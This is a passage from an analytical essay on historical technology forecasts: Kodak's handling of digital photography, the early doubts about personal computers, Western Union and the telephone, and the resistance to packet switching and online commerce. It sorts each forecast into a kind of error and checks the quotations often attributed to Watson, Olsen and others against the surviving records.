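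High prices, poor prints and inconvenient equipment caused the delay. Canon beat Sony to market in 1986 with a $2,595 camera, but a buyer also needed a $2,695 viewer to see the pictures and a $6,500 printer to print them, for a total of $11,790. *Popular Photography* compared the prints to pictures on cheap newsprint. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2023), also a draft, describes cameras of the 1990s that needed ten AA batteries to take 70 pictures. Home computers had too little memory for large image files, and in 1996 an inkjet printer could take ten minutes to print one colour page. In 1981 a Kodak manager had said publicly that electronic cameras did not meet amateurs' needs on cost, convenience, quality or size, and that remained true for most amateurs for more than fifteen years.

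### Film as the yardstick

Kodak's executives measured digital cameras against film. In 1982 Fallon told an industry convention that a frame of Kodak's new 35-millimetre film recorded as much information as an electronic camera with about 18.5 million pixels. In 1986 Kodak built the first sensor with more than a million pixels, and a senior manager said when presenting it that it still held only one-fifteenth as much information as a frame of film.

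Most customers were not getting the equivalent of 18.5 million pixels from their film. Harvey said in a speech in November 1981 that 80 percent of the film cameras in use had cost less than $50, and that their pictures were comparable to those of a digital camera with a little over 2 million pixels. A forecast depends heavily on which figure it uses as the target. If the number of pixels in an affordable camera doubled every two years (an invented rate), starting from the Mavica's 279,300, it would pass 2 million in less than six years but take about twelve to reach 18.5 million.

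So Kodak knew of a lower, more relevant threshold in the year Barabba made the study. It's unclear which threshold the study used, but resolution turned out not to be the main obstacle. Kodak's 1986 sensor could already produce a 4-by-6-inch print about as sharp as one from film, which Barabba's study had reportedly treated as a tipping point for digital cameras. But the camera built around it had a 15-pound power supply and cost at least $11,500, and another thirteen years passed before people worldwide bought a million digital cameras in a year.

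Judging digital photography by film's standards did more harm to Kodak's products than to its forecasts. The Photo CD, which went on sale in 1992, was a disc of high-quality scans that customers could order when they had their film developed. Each scan had about 18 million pixels, and Kodak hoped that people who saw them would no longer accept the pictures from rivals' electronic cameras. Reviewers agreed that the quality was far better, but consumers did not want the Photo CD. A television could show only about a sixteenth of the detail, and the player cost $350 to $500, at least seven times as much as the typical customer's camera.

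The Photo CD is the closest Kodak's history comes to a clear wrong-measure error. The company used film's resolution as its standard and misjudged what consumers would buy, although it had better information in Harvey's speech and in the specifications of a television set. Another explanation for the failure is that Kodak sold the product to the wrong people. The Photo CD would have suited estate agents and professional photographers, but Kodak aimed it at consumers because its consumer division had the most money to promote it. The two explanations are compatible, since professionals had a use for the extra detail.

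Sharpness still mattered to people buying film. In 1996 Kodak and four Japanese companies introduced the Advanced Photo System, a smaller film format with some digital features. They expected to sell eight million cameras in 1997 but sold fewer than half that, partly because the pictures were less sharp than those from ordinary 35-millimetre film. An evaluator who ignored resolution would have misjudged that product too.

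### Foresight without a profit

Kodak's spending suggests that its managers both expected digital photography and acted on that expectation. *How Kodak Failed* argues that Kodak did little with its ten years except use digital technology to prop up film, and the Photo CD and the Advanced Photo System support that charge. But Kodak gave a third of its research budget to digital technology from the early 1980s, and sold dozens of digital products. In 1992 one securities analyst complained that a "10-year panic in electronic photography" was costing the company $200 million to $400 million a year. In the mid-1990s Fisher and his finance chief even tried to sell the whole company, and held talks with Xerox, Intel and Hewlett-Packard, among others. They would have had little reason to do that if they thought film was safe.

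Shih thinks the managers saw digital photography coming but had no profitable response to it. Film was hard to make. Kodak laid as many as 24 chemical layers on a roll 60 inches wide, moving at 300 feet per minute, in the dark, and only two other companies could seriously compete. Any good engineer, however, could buy the parts for a digital camera and assemble them. Kodak could therefore lead in digital cameras, as it did in the United States in 2004 and 2005, without earning anything like its old profits. Film production was also hard to scale down. Film had a limited shelf life, and once a year's sales of one type fell below a single production roll, every way of making less of it raised the cost.

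Shih is defending a business he ran, and he joined Kodak only in 1997. Stephen Waybright, an engineer at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, commented on the article that the company had squandered its lead before 1997. He writes that by 1993 engineers could project when people would send pictures electronically for printing, but Kodak wanted digital products only where they would not take sales from film. Moon (2019), in *Missed Moments*, a master's thesis based on Kodak's archives, similarly argues that Kodak's major misstep was not wanting to create a consumer market for digital photography, as it once had for snapshots.

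Kodak probably could not have created such a market much earlier. Sony designed the Mavica for consumers but had to turn to newspapers instead. In 1994 Kodak built a consumer camera, the QuickTake, which Apple sold for $749. It sold 80,000 units in its first year, eight times as many digital cameras as all makers had sold before, but Apple was still disappointed and dropped the line within a few years. Waybright's criticism is harder to answer because it concerns a service that Kodak might have built rather than cameras that few people were ready to buy, though it is a recollection from long afterward.

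I would put most of Kodak's trouble down to profits, and only a small part to its forecasts of the technology.

### Prints and phones

Kodak did make one large mistake in forecasting what people would do with their pictures. Shih concedes that management did not fully recognise how digital photography would affect printing. For a long time, people at the company assumed customers would keep ordering prints on photographic paper.

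In 2005 Kodak named Antonio Perez, a former Hewlett-Packard executive, as its chief executive, and in 2007 it launched a line of home inkjet printers. The printers cost about $50 more than rival models, but the ink cost half as much, so the plan depended on customers who printed a lot. Industry forecasts that people would print more digital pictures had encouraged the move. Apple also introduced the iPhone in 2007. Phones with good cameras and large screens soon made a separate camera unnecessary for most people and let them share pictures without printing them.

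This was a missed-use error, and the new use made print quality a less useful measure. It did not invalidate Barabba's estimate, because digital cameras had overtaken film before the phones arrived. But it hurt the printer business, which Kodak was counting on to replace film as a source of profit.

Wishful thinking may have influenced Kodak's forecast. Polaroid also depended on film sales, and its chief executive, Gary DiCamillo, said in 1997 that "without hard copy we're in deep trouble." But outsiders with no film factories to protect also assumed that people would print their digital photos. In 2000 two analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers advised that Kodak needed its own inkjet technology, because they expected people to do much of their digital printing at home and ink was nearly as profitable as film.

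A forecaster could have asked how quickly a person can show a picture to somebody far away, and film would have scored badly. There were early signs that this mattered. In 1976 Sasson wrote about sending pictures, and in the 1980s newspapers bought electronic cameras because journalists could send pictures by telephone. In 1989 CBS used a Kodak transmitter to get pictures out of Tiananmen Square when the Chinese government blocked its satellite link. But to forecast what ordinary families would do, someone would also have had to foresee cheap mobile networks and that nearly everyone would carry a screen.

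### Camera makers and securities analysts

Kodak was not the only company to carry its old standards into the new market. strategy+business' *The Shaping of New Product Features* summarises a 2010 working paper in which Mary Benner and Mary Tripsas collected the features of all 682 consumer digital cameras that 83 firms introduced in the United States from 1991 to 2006. Most of the firms came from photography, computers or consumer electronics, and their backgrounds showed in what they built:

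- Photography firms were first with high resolution, optical zoom and removable storage. Only in 2001 did half of them offer cameras that could record short films.
- Consumer electronics firms, which already made camcorders, added video two years earlier and led on LCD screens.
- Computer firms added editing software and let the camera double as a webcam, but were late with resolution, zoom and video.

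The differences faded as firms gained experience. This is much better evidence than one company's history because it covers every camera, not only the famous failures. But it shows which features firms chose, not why they chose them. A camcorder maker may have added video early because it already knew how, whatever its managers thought buyers wanted. Laboratory studies, some of which use digital cameras, come closer to isolating the effect of comparing a new product with an old one. The pattern also held in all three industries, so a firm could see the camera through its earlier business even if it had no old product to protect.

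Investors judged Kodak's digital business against the profit on film. Vinokurova and Kapoor cite a 2010 study by Benner, who looked at securities analysts covering digital photography and internet telephony and argues that analysts tend to be sceptical when established firms invest in disruptive technologies. The complaint about Kodak's "panic" is an example. Analysts who were wrong about the technology could still be right about the investment, since Kodak's digital business lost money for years after 1992. Their job was to forecast earnings, so comparing the new business with film was reasonable, but it would have been a poor way to forecast how many people would own a digital camera.

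## Personal computers: forecasts and how they turned out

Kodak's managers left enough documents to show what they expected of digital photography, but most of the famous wrong forecasts about computers survive as single sentences, some of which no document supports. The better-documented judgements are less quotable and went wrong in several ways.

### Watson and the five computers

Thomas Watson Sr., the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five computers. Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) found no speech or document containing the remark. The earliest mention it found was in a 1986 message on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and that message may have drawn on a San Diego newspaper column. Kevin Maney, who wrote a book about Watson, also doubts the quote in an article quoted in *a fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (2005), and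 the IEEE Computer Society calls it "probably apocryphal".

The figure of five may come from a real forecast. According to IBM's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2007), Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told stockholders in 1953 about a sales trip for the 701, IBM's first scientific computer. The company visited 20 potential customers, expecting five orders, and got 18. That forecast was too low, but it covered one trip and one very expensive machine. According to *History of Computer Communications*, IBM's staff had once expected to find customers for about thirty scientific computers, and the younger Watson was amazed that customers stayed when the price doubled. IBM had nearly 20 orders within months of announcing the 701 in April 1952, so the estimate of thirty was, if anything, a little high.

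The elder Watson did misjudge computers, though not as the legend has it. In the late 1940s the builders of ENIAC won a contract to make a computer for the insurer Prudential. IBM started a project in response, but *The machine that built IBM* (2026) reports that the project ended because Watson refused to approve magnetic-tape storage. His son wrote in a memoir that Watson at first expected computers to have no effect on IBM's business, because he put punch-card machines and giant computers in "totally separate realms".

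IBM's punch-card machines did companies' bookkeeping, and Watson apparently thought of computers as something for scientists. He seems to have overlooked bookkeeping as a use for computers rather than judged them bad at it, which is surprising because an insurer was already paying for one. However, the evidence comes from his son, who pushed IBM into electronics and had some reason to remember his father as the obstacle.

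Rosenberg thinks people expected little of computers in the late 1940s mainly because the machines still lacked an important complement, the transistor, which later replaced unreliable vacuum tubes. Bell Labs invented the transistor in December 1947 and announced it the next year. *The New York Times* reported the announcement in a weekly column of radio news and suggested that the device might improve hearing aids.

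IBM's forecast for its next big seller was much further off than any forecast of five computers. The company expected to sell 50 of its 650 model, a smaller machine that rented for less than $4,000 a month, but it produced nearly 2,000, according to the Computer History Museum. IBM set the rent itself, so it already knew the most useful figure. It probably underestimated how many organisations would take a computer at that price, which would make this an adoption error.

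The marketing scholars Schnaars and Carvalho studied expectations about computers from the 1940s to 1964. According to the IT History Society's summary, they found that forecasters were pessimistic in the 1940s, wildly optimistic for most of the 1950s and realistic from 1958. Schnaars and Carvalho began their paper with the Watson quotation and ended by calling it misleading.

### Aiken and the department store

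Howard Aiken of Harvard, who designed one of the first large automatic calculators, did make the remark that people quote against him. He said in the mid-1950s that it would be "the most amazing coincidence" if a machine for solving differential equations had the same basic logic as one for making out a department store's bills. Rosenberg treats this as a failure of imagination, arguing that Aiken saw the computer only as a tool for esoteric scientific problems.

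The philosopher Jack Copeland argues in *Unfair to Aiken* (2004) that Aiken's critics have ignored the context. *Differential Equations and Department Stores* (2021) quotes a passage that gives some of that context. Aiken was lecturing on the needs of business, and he argued that scientific work involves a little data and a lot of processing, while business work involves a lot of data and rather shallow processing. A machine designed for scientific work would therefore be far from ideal for business.

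Manufacturers evidently agreed with Aiken. IBM sold the 701 to scientists and a separate model, the 702, to businesses, and for years afterward some computers came with optional instructions for one kind of work or the other. Aiken asked what each job required, much as Simpson and Sawyer did with engines for warships, and he was right about the computers of the day.

Aiken's remark was a bad guide to the 1960s, when IBM sold a single family of computers, the System/360, for both scientific and business work. If he meant it as a long-term forecast, it was a wrong-rate error. Once hardware became cheap enough, a general-purpose machine was the better purchase even if it wasted some of its capacity on each job.

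### Olsen and the computer at home

Ken Olsen was a founder and the president of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the leading maker of minicomputers. He is supposed to have told the World Future Society in Boston in 1977 that there was "no reason for any individual to have a computer in their home". In *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote* (2016), the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole traced the line to a 1984 book of failed predictions, which took it from a 1982 interview with David Ahl. Nobody in that discussion had found a record from 1977.

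Olsen later said that people had misunderstood him and that he had been objecting to a central computer that ran the whole household. His example was someone who takes food from the refrigerator at night and doesn't want to report it to the computer that plans the meals. Snopes accepts this explanation and classes the usual interpretation of his remark as a legend.

But Ahl, a computer journalist who had worked at DEC, also described Olsen turning down personal computers. According to Ahl (1984), in *Digital*, DEC engineers showed the company's operations committee two prototype personal computers in May 1974. The committee was divided and left the decision to Olsen. He could not see why anyone would want their own computer when they could have easy access to a PDP-10, a large DEC machine that many people used at once through terminals. Another prototype was also turned down about three years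 later, around the time Apple announced the Apple II.

The magazine *Popular Computing* gave a different version in October 1984, in which Ahl presented the plan himself and Olsen could see no reason for anyone to want a computer in the home. The 1977 quotation could be a memory of that meeting with the wrong date and place. Either way, the story depends on Ahl, whose plan Olsen had turned down.

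Olsen's own account fits Ahl's quite well. In the Smithsonian's 1988 *Ken Olsen Interview*, he said that a terminal had long given people everything they now got from a personal computer. His family used to play Scrabble on a terminal connected by telephone to a computer at DEC.

He also gave a business reason for staying out. He said personal computers were so easy to make that "you could build them in your basement", and he thought that at one time 500 or 700 companies were making them. DEC chose to work on networks instead. Shih similarly explained Kodak's trouble by arguing that a company can see a product coming and still find no profit in it. But Olsen gave his reason long after the decision, and DEC had launched three personal computers of its own in the meantime.

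If Ahl's 1974 story is accurate, Olsen judged personal computers by the wrong measure. He considered one person working directly with a computer, which is how personal computers came to be used, but he judged the idea by what that person could do at the keyboard, and a terminal connected to a big machine was bound to do more. Cost and independence were better measures. In 1975 a small company called MITS began selling the Altair, a kit computer that cost about $1,900 with everything it needed to run programs in the BASIC language, and thousands of hobbyists bought one. DEC's own small computer, the PDP-8, had cost $18,000 in the 1960s and later about $8,000, and few people outside a university or a large company could get time on a PDP-10.

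People inside DEC had considered those measures. In December 1969 the computer designer Gordon Bell sent the operations committee a six-page memo. Bell (1969), in *A Congeries on the Computer-in-the-home Market*, called the market inevitable and asked why anyone would want to make the telephone company bigger by running everything from large central machines. He listed dozens of uses:

- teaching children arithmetic and typing
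- billing and appointments for doctors and lawyers who worked from home, which he thought was the surest place to start
- games, letters, address lists and income tax
- shopping from home
- control of the furnace, the lights and the burglar alarm, which he thought "a bit way out"

So Olsen was right to find home control far-fetched, but it was only one item on a list his committee had received more than four years before seeing the prototypes. Bell's main difficulty was the price, which in 1969 was the price of a car or a house.

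Gordon Moore, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, later recalled a proposal for a home computer whose suggested use was storing recipes. Bell's memo also included recipes, along with a program that would work out the cheapest adequate diet. Someone who had heard only about recipes could reasonably have turned the idea down, and a better measure would not have helped them. If Moore's recollection is accurate, this was a missed-use error.

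Olsen apparently used a minicomputer maker's measure again in 1983, when *Business Week* quoted him as predicting that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business" because users wanted to share files. O'Toole found the quotation only in a Google Books extract and had not checked it in print, but Olsen made a similar argument to the Smithsonian in 1988, saying that no organisation would leave its key data on somebody's desk. He had a point about key data, but it was not a good test of whether businesses would buy personal computers, because many were buying them for work that one person did alone.

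### VisiCalc

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, made this obvious. It showed a grid of numbers and formulas, and when the user changed one number, it recalculated all the others that depended on it. Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston began work on it in 1978 and showed it publicly in April 1979. According to *The first decade of personal computing* (Ahl, 1984), it was the first program that could justify buying a whole computer. It ran first on the Apple II, which had been on sale since 1977, and gave business people a reason to buy one.

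Mike Markkula, who put $91,000 of his own money into Apple, told Ahl in 1977 that Apple did not want to be a small-business computer company and that 4 kilobytes of memory for the user was more than adequate. Markkula predicted better than Olsen whether people would buy personal computers, but he too failed to foresee how important business use would be. People also bought personal computers to play games, which sold in much larger numbers than business programs in 1980, so the spreadsheet cannot account for all of Apple's sales after 1979.

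The need for something like VisiCalc had been visible for a decade. In the 1969 memo, Bell described a one-page program his wife had written to record the family's spending in about 20 categories, add it up by month and draw a bar chart. A forecaster who read the memo would still have had to guess that office managers, who had budgets to plan, would want such a program more than families did.

Rosenberg reports that mainframe makers at about this time dismissed the personal computer as a "hacker's toy" with no prospects in business. He takes the phrase from a 1994 newspaper article and names nobody who used it, so we can't check what they measured. The phrase was a fair description of the machines of 1975. The Altair came without a keyboard or a screen, and its owners learned to set the volume on a tape recorder by listening to the screech of the data. Anyone who still called the personal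 computer a toy after seeing VisiCalc was probably thinking of a mainframe's work, such as a large company's payroll, when a manager only wanted to redo a budget quickly. That would be a wrong-measure error. Before VisiCalc came out in 1979, the mistake was more likely a missed use.

IBM began shipping its personal computer in September 1981. It had shipped 13,000 by the end of the year and an estimated 500,000 by the start of 1984. Ahl's magazine, *Creative Computing*, wrote at the launch that IBM had done "just about everything right". Adam Osborne, who sold a rival computer, talked in March 1982 as if IBM's arrival hardly mattered, and Apple took out a full-page advertisement to welcome IBM. IBM had published the machine's specifications, and other companies rushed to supply programs and add-ons, which greatly helped its sales. Ahl does not say whether Osborne or Apple had considered these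 products, so we can only say that they misjudged how widely the machine would be adopted.

### Drum's objection

Kevin Drum argued in Mother Jones in 2016 that people did not generally underestimate personal computers, or at least not for long. Early programs such as VisiCalc and the word processor Electric Pencil were good enough for most people to see the machines' promise. By 1983, when the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 came out for the IBM PC, everyone took personal computers seriously. Drum thinks we believe otherwise because we remember mockery only when its target went on to succeed.

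Drum gives no survey or sales forecast, but the early history of the industry mostly supports him. The number of companies making microcomputers rose from two to 27 during 1975. The organiser of the first West Coast Computer Faire, in 1977, hoped for 7,000 to 10,000 visitors, and more than 13,000 came. The doubters were mostly at companies that already made computers, and their doubts did not last long. The main American computer conference added a personal computing festival in 1978, and by 1981 the festival was as big as the rest of the conference.

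Drum also says that Olsen was "talking his book", since he sold minicomputers and had an incentive to disparage anything smaller. That is a good reason to discount what Olsen told *Business Week*. DEC was making more personal computers than it could sell, which is better evidence of what the company expected. An analyst estimated that DEC built 35,000 in one quarter and shipped 19,000. Ahl wrote that the Professional, the model Olsen expected to sell best, "fell flat on its face". DEC had designed it for industrial customers, priced it at $8,500 and up, and released it with very little software.

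### The home-computer price war

Companies that sold to households made a much more expensive mistake in the other direction. In 1980 the British inventor Clive Sinclair announced a computer for under $200. Toy makers, watch makers and electronics firms invested in the market, in effect forecasting that families would buy computers at prices that left a profit. Jack Tramiel of Commodore then started cutting prices.

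| Computer | Price in spring 1982 | Lowest price in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments 99/4A | $349 | $100 |
| Atari 400 | $349 | $89 |
| Radio Shack Color Computer | $379 | $199 |
| Commodore 64 | $499 | $200 |
| Commodore VIC-20 | $199 | under $100 |

Atari was selling its machine for $89, less than it cost to make. In June 1983 Texas Instruments announced the largest loss in its history, and three months later it left the home-computer business. The toy company Mattel and the watch company Timex also left. Milton Bradley, which had invested heavily in add-ons for the Atari and Texas Instruments machines, faced enormous losses and sold itself to a rival. In 1984 Warner Communications sold Atari to Tramiel, who had by then left Commodore.

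Families did buy home computers, and Commodore did very well two Christmases in a row. The losing companies were wrong about what they could charge, and perhaps about how much families would use the machines. In a 1982 magazine extract cited in the discussion of Olsen's quotation, also unchecked, Olsen remarks that home computers were sitting unused in closets. The losing companies' mistake was partly an optimistic adoption error and partly a failure to foresee what competitors would do, which none of the four errors really covers. It was not a wrong-measure error, because they were not judging the home computer by a mainframe's standards.

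Falling prices also upset more modest forecasts. In 1977 someone proposed putting coin-operated computers in public libraries, assuming that most people would never be able to afford one. Computers became cheap so quickly that the idea died. That same year, researchers at Stanford and in New Jersey were promoting conferences held by computer, but had to wait four or five years for modem prices to fall.

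## The telephone, packet switching and the early internet

The famously wrong predictions attributed to Watson and Olsen are hard to trace, but Elisha Gray wrote of his doubts about the telephone in letters at the time. Gray was a professional inventor who had co-owned Western Electric, a supplier to Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company. He came within hours of the telephone patent but did not pursue it, largely because he judged the telephone by how much business a telegraph wire could handle.

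### Gray and the talking telegraph

In the early 1870s inventors of telegraph equipment wanted above all to build a multiplex, a system that could send many messages down one wire at once. Until 1872 a wire carried one message at a time, so companies had to string more wire to add capacity. That year Western Union doubled the capacity of its network by adopting a system that sent two messages at once, one from each end. According to *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1981), anyone who could multiply capacity several times more could charge almost any price.

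In 1874 Gray found that a wire could carry several musical tones at once. He saw that this might let him send music, a separate telegraph message on each tone, or the human voice. When he demonstrated his equipment, one Western Union official predicted that operators would in time talk to one another instead of telegraphing. The industry's leading journal, *The Telegrapher*, pointed out that a German schoolmaster, Johann Reis, had already built a "telephone" in 1861 and that it had remained a curiosity. Opinions like that discouraged Gray, and he set aside his work on sending the voice.

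In October 1875 Elisha Gray told his patent attorney that a talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present", because the industry could "do more business over a line by methods already in use". Later that month he saw two boys playing with a pair of cans joined by a string, and realised how to build an electric version. He waited more than three months to file a notice of the idea. It reached the Patent Office on 14 February 1876, a few hours after an application from Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of the deaf. Gray's attorney thought they could still contest Bell's application but advised against it. Gray's backer, a manufacturer of dental equipment, told him to concentrate on the multiplex telegraph.

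The October letter was reasonable, since nobody had yet sent intelligible speech down a wire by Gray's or Bell's methods. But in June 1876 Gray watched Bell demonstrate a working telephone and still thought its commercial value would be limited. This was a wrong-measure error, because he judged the telephone by business per line, as his own letter shows. That measure suited a telegraph company with long, expensive wires to fill, but not a device that anyone could use without an operator, over a wire that might run only from a merchant's house to his office. Bell's company began by leasing telephones in pairs for that sort of use.

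Bell judged the telephone better at the time. Two weeks after filing, and before he had heard any speech through his instrument, he wrote to his father that he was sure of "fame, fortune and success". *Bell and Gray* (Hounshell, 1976) traces the two men's different fates partly to their professions, since Bell was a speech teacher and Gray a professional inventor. Bell's confidence is weak evidence on its own, because inventors are often sure of success and we mostly read the letters of those who turned out to be right. But he had started out working on the multiplex telegraph, like Gray, and his backer, Gardiner Hubbard, kept urging him to stick to it. Bell apparently kept working on the telephone because he cared about the voice.

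### What Western Union decided

In the popular story, Bell offered Western Union his patent for $100,000, and a committee replied in a memo that the device was "hardly more than a toy". Wondermark's *True Stuff*, which draws on research by Phil Lapsley, did not find that text in any document up to 1950. It seems to have first appeared in print in 1968, in an engineering journal, and the man who published it had combined two versions he had come across among engineers in Boston. In a differently worded version, in *Quotes on the Phone*, the committee worries in 1876 about the cost of a central exchange, although the first telephone exchange did not open until January 1878.

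Rosenberg repeats the $100,000 offer as fact. The figure comes only from a 1915 recollection by Bell's assistant Thomas Watson. Western Union probably did turn down some offer from Hubbard, but nobody has found a record of its reasons.

The best account of what Western Union's president, William Orton, thought of the telephone comes from Chauncey Depew, a railroad lawyer. Late in 1876 Hubbard offered Depew a one-sixth share in the invention for $10,000, and Depew asked Orton's advice. In his 1924 memoir, Depew wrote that Orton said there was nothing in the scheme "except as a toy", and that if it had any value Western Union could use Gray's rights to take the business away. Depew wrote this almost fifty years later, and Orton had a motive to discourage him, since Hubbard had campaigned against Western Union in the courts and in Congress.

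Western Union's spending is better evidence than whatever Orton told Depew, and it shows that the company did not ignore the telephone. Western Union bought Gray's patents, hired Thomas Edison to design a better telephone and put it into production the next year. By 1878 Bell's side felt forced to sue.

"Toy" was also a fair description of Bell's early telephone. American Heritage's *Innovator* (2025) quotes his assistant as saying it was better suited to developing "the American voice and lungs" than to conversation, and credits Edison with improving the transmitter. If Orton believed what he said, he made a wrong-rate error, and Edison, his own company's inventor, soon helped to prove him wrong.

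In 1879, after Orton's death, Western Union agreed to leave the telephone business in return for Bell's promise to stay out of telegraphy. The bargain suggests the company valued the telegraph more, though it might have signed because it expected to lose the lawsuit. Rosenberg thinks Bell was short-sighted too, because he titled his patent "Improvements in Telegraphy". But the patent grew out of telegraph work, and Bell's letter to his father is a better guide to what he expected.

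### Circuits and packets

Telephone companies connected callers by *circuit switching*. Switches set up a complete path between two callers and reserved it for them until they hung up, even while neither was speaking.

In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, designed a different kind of network. He wanted one that could survive a nuclear attack, and the telephone system depended on too few switching centres to do so. Donald Davies of Britain's National Physical Laboratory had the same idea independently in 1965 and named it *packet switching*.

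In Baran's design, equipment at the edge of the network cuts everything people send, whether speech or data, into blocks of 1,024 bits. Each block, or packet, carries its destination and a serial number. Small computers at the junctions read the destination and pass the packet along the best free line. Each computer keeps a copy until the next one confirms that the packet has arrived intact, and if no confirmation comes, it sends the copy by another route. Equipment at the far end puts the packets back in order.

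Digital speech at the time took 64,000 bits a second, so a packet could hold about 16 milliseconds of speech. Baran planned to use lines that carried 1.54 million bits a second, which could send a packet in less than a millisecond. The line would be free for other people's packets the rest of the time.

### Baran at AT&T

The Air Force wanted AT&T to build the network because the company had a monopoly on long-distance calls in the United States, but AT&T refused. The details come mostly from Baran, in O'Neill (1990), *An Interview with Paul Baran*, and in a 2001 interview with Wired, so the AT&T engineers' own account is missing. Baran told Wired that he believed nothing about this history unless he could find it in writing from the time.

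By his account, AT&T's engineers had in mind three telephone rules, one of which was that a call could pass through at most five switched links. Analog lines add noise and distortion at every stage, much as a videotape of a videotape loses quality, and Baran's packets might pass through far more than five. But a junction that handles only digital signals just has to tell a one from a zero to send out a clean copy. The five-link limit was therefore correct for AT&T's equipment but did not apply to Baran's.

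Another rule was that every part had to be nearly perfect. A circuit works only when all its links do, so if each of 20 links works 99 percent of the time, the whole circuit works only about 82 percent of the time. In Baran's network, a packet that met a broken link would take another route. His simulations showed that a network with about three times the minimum number of links would keep nearly all its surviving junctions connected after heavy damage. In *The Beginnings of Packet Switching* (2002), Baran recalls that this point drew "livid words" from otherwise competent engineers.

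The engineers also assumed that a conversation needed an unbroken connection. One of them asked Baran whether he really meant to open the switch in the middle of a call. When Baran said yes, the engineer rolled his eyes at his colleagues.

These errors came from using the wrong measure, and people in the same company had the better one. The digital engineers at Bell Labs easily understood Baran, but AT&T's headquarters considered those engineers impractical. Ed David, a Bell Labs executive, once invited Baran and a chief engineer from the telephone company to his house and translated between them, describing Baran's ideas almost in terms of the part numbers of AT&T's equipment.

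Some objections were sound at the time. The most common, according to Lawrence Roberts's *The ARPANET & Computer Networks* (1995), was that the computers at the junctions would quickly run out of memory for waiting packets. Nobody had yet built a packet network, so Baran could answer only with simulations. RAND's *Recommendation to the Air Staff Development of the Distributed Adaptive Message-Block Network* (1965) conceded that reviewers had found technical difficulties, which RAND thought minor changes would fix, and that there could be "no certainty of success". The ARPANET, the first large packet network, which Roberts ran for the US Defense Department's research agency, had four junctions working by December 1969. Roberts reports that the worry about memory soon faded.

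Delay was a fair concern too. Baran allowed up to half a second for speech to cross the network, which is an awkward pause in a conversation.

Packet switching needs more computing than circuit switching but less line capacity, because computers send data in bursts and many users can share a line. Roberts later calculated that computing was the larger cost in the early 1960s, and that packets became cheaper than circuits for data in about 1969 and for voice in about 1978. So an engineer who said in 1964 that packets would cost too much was probably right at the time. But RAND told the Air Force that a communications system normally took about ten years to develop, so the relevant costs were those of the mid-1970s. By then packets were cheaper for data, though not yet for the telephone calls that Baran also wanted to carry.

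Rejecting packet switching because of its cost was therefore a wrong-rate error for data. Roberts thinks anyone could have worked out the trend in the mid-1960s, but he did the calculation himself only in 1974, when he was running a company that sold packet switching.

AT&T also had a commercial reason to reject Baran's network. Baran recalled Jack Osterman of AT&T telling him that it couldn't possibly work, and that if it did, AT&T would not create a competitor to itself. Roberts blames reactions like these for the military's failure to build the network. But by Baran's account, RAND and the Air Force were ready to go ahead without AT&T. The Defense Department then gave the job to an agency that Baran thought was sure to botch it, and in 1966 he advised a friend at the Pentagon not to fund the project.

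The ARPANET's planners misjudged what people would use it for. Of the five reasons they gave in 1967 for building it, four were about sharing programs, data or computing power between distant machines, and the other was electronic mail. Sharing did save money at first. Roberts estimated in 1973 that the network's users would have had to spend three times as much on computers without it. He later wrote that once he had cheap computers of his own, using distant ones no longer saved him anything.

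### Stoll, Metcalfe and Krugman

In December 1966 Baran told the American Marketing Association that by 2000 people would shop through a television set. A customer would pick the hardware department, then tools, and then call up an independent evaluation of two drills. Some of his listeners were furious and told him that people shop because they enjoy it.

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for a book about catching a hacker, made a similar objection in *Newsweek* in 1995. He asked why his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. According to Quartz, he also argued that buyers needed to touch the goods and deal with people, and that there was no reliable way to pay over the internet. Amazon opened its online bookshop that July.

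Stoll misjudged how fast online trade would grow because he relied on sales, a relevant measure that showed only where it stood in 1995. He also judged it by personal service, a shop's own measure that hardly mattered for buying a book. He was right that the internet lacked a trustworthy way to pay, but one arrived soon afterward. Quartz calls every claim in the essay wrong, which is too harsh. Stoll wrote that no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher, and Quartz itself says that online learning did not replace classrooms. Shops also still take most retail spending.

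Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, the standard way to link computers within a building, predicted in *InfoWorld* in December 1995 that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. His reasons included overloaded lines and poor security. He was right to ask whether the network could carry its traffic, but he made a wrong-rate error because operators added capacity faster than he expected.

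In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted in the magazine *Red Herring* that the internet's growth would slow drastically, and that by about 2005 its effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. He disputed Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. A network of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Krugman objected that most people have nothing to say to each other, so most of those pairs are worth little.

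That is a reasonable point about messages between individuals, which are all a fax machine sends. But an online shop or reference site can be useful to millions of people who never write to one another. Amazon was already three years old, so such uses were visible to Krugman, and his mistake looks more like using the wrong measure than overlooking a use. He was partly right about growth. Quartz's figures of 14 million users in 1993, 361 million in 2000 and nearly two billion in 2010 imply that growth slowed from about 59 percent a year before 2000 to about 19 percent a year afterward. But the number of people joining each year roughly tripled. Krugman later said that he had meant the piece to be provocative, not a careful forecast.

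### Two forecasts that did better

In 1982 the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation that Baran had co-founded, reported to the US National Science Foundation on *videotex*, a type of home information service that sent pages of text to a screen and let people send requests back. It estimated that about 40 percent of American households would have a two-way service by the end of the century. In 2000, about the same share had internet access.

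The institute was right about the service but wrong about the equipment, since commercial videotex failed in the United States within a few years. Its researchers began with what a household might do with a two-way connection, such as shopping, banking and sending messages, rather than asking whether a screen of text was as good as a newspaper or a shop. The match with 40 percent may be partly luck. They also imagined that by 1998 families would work and go to school at home, but few did.

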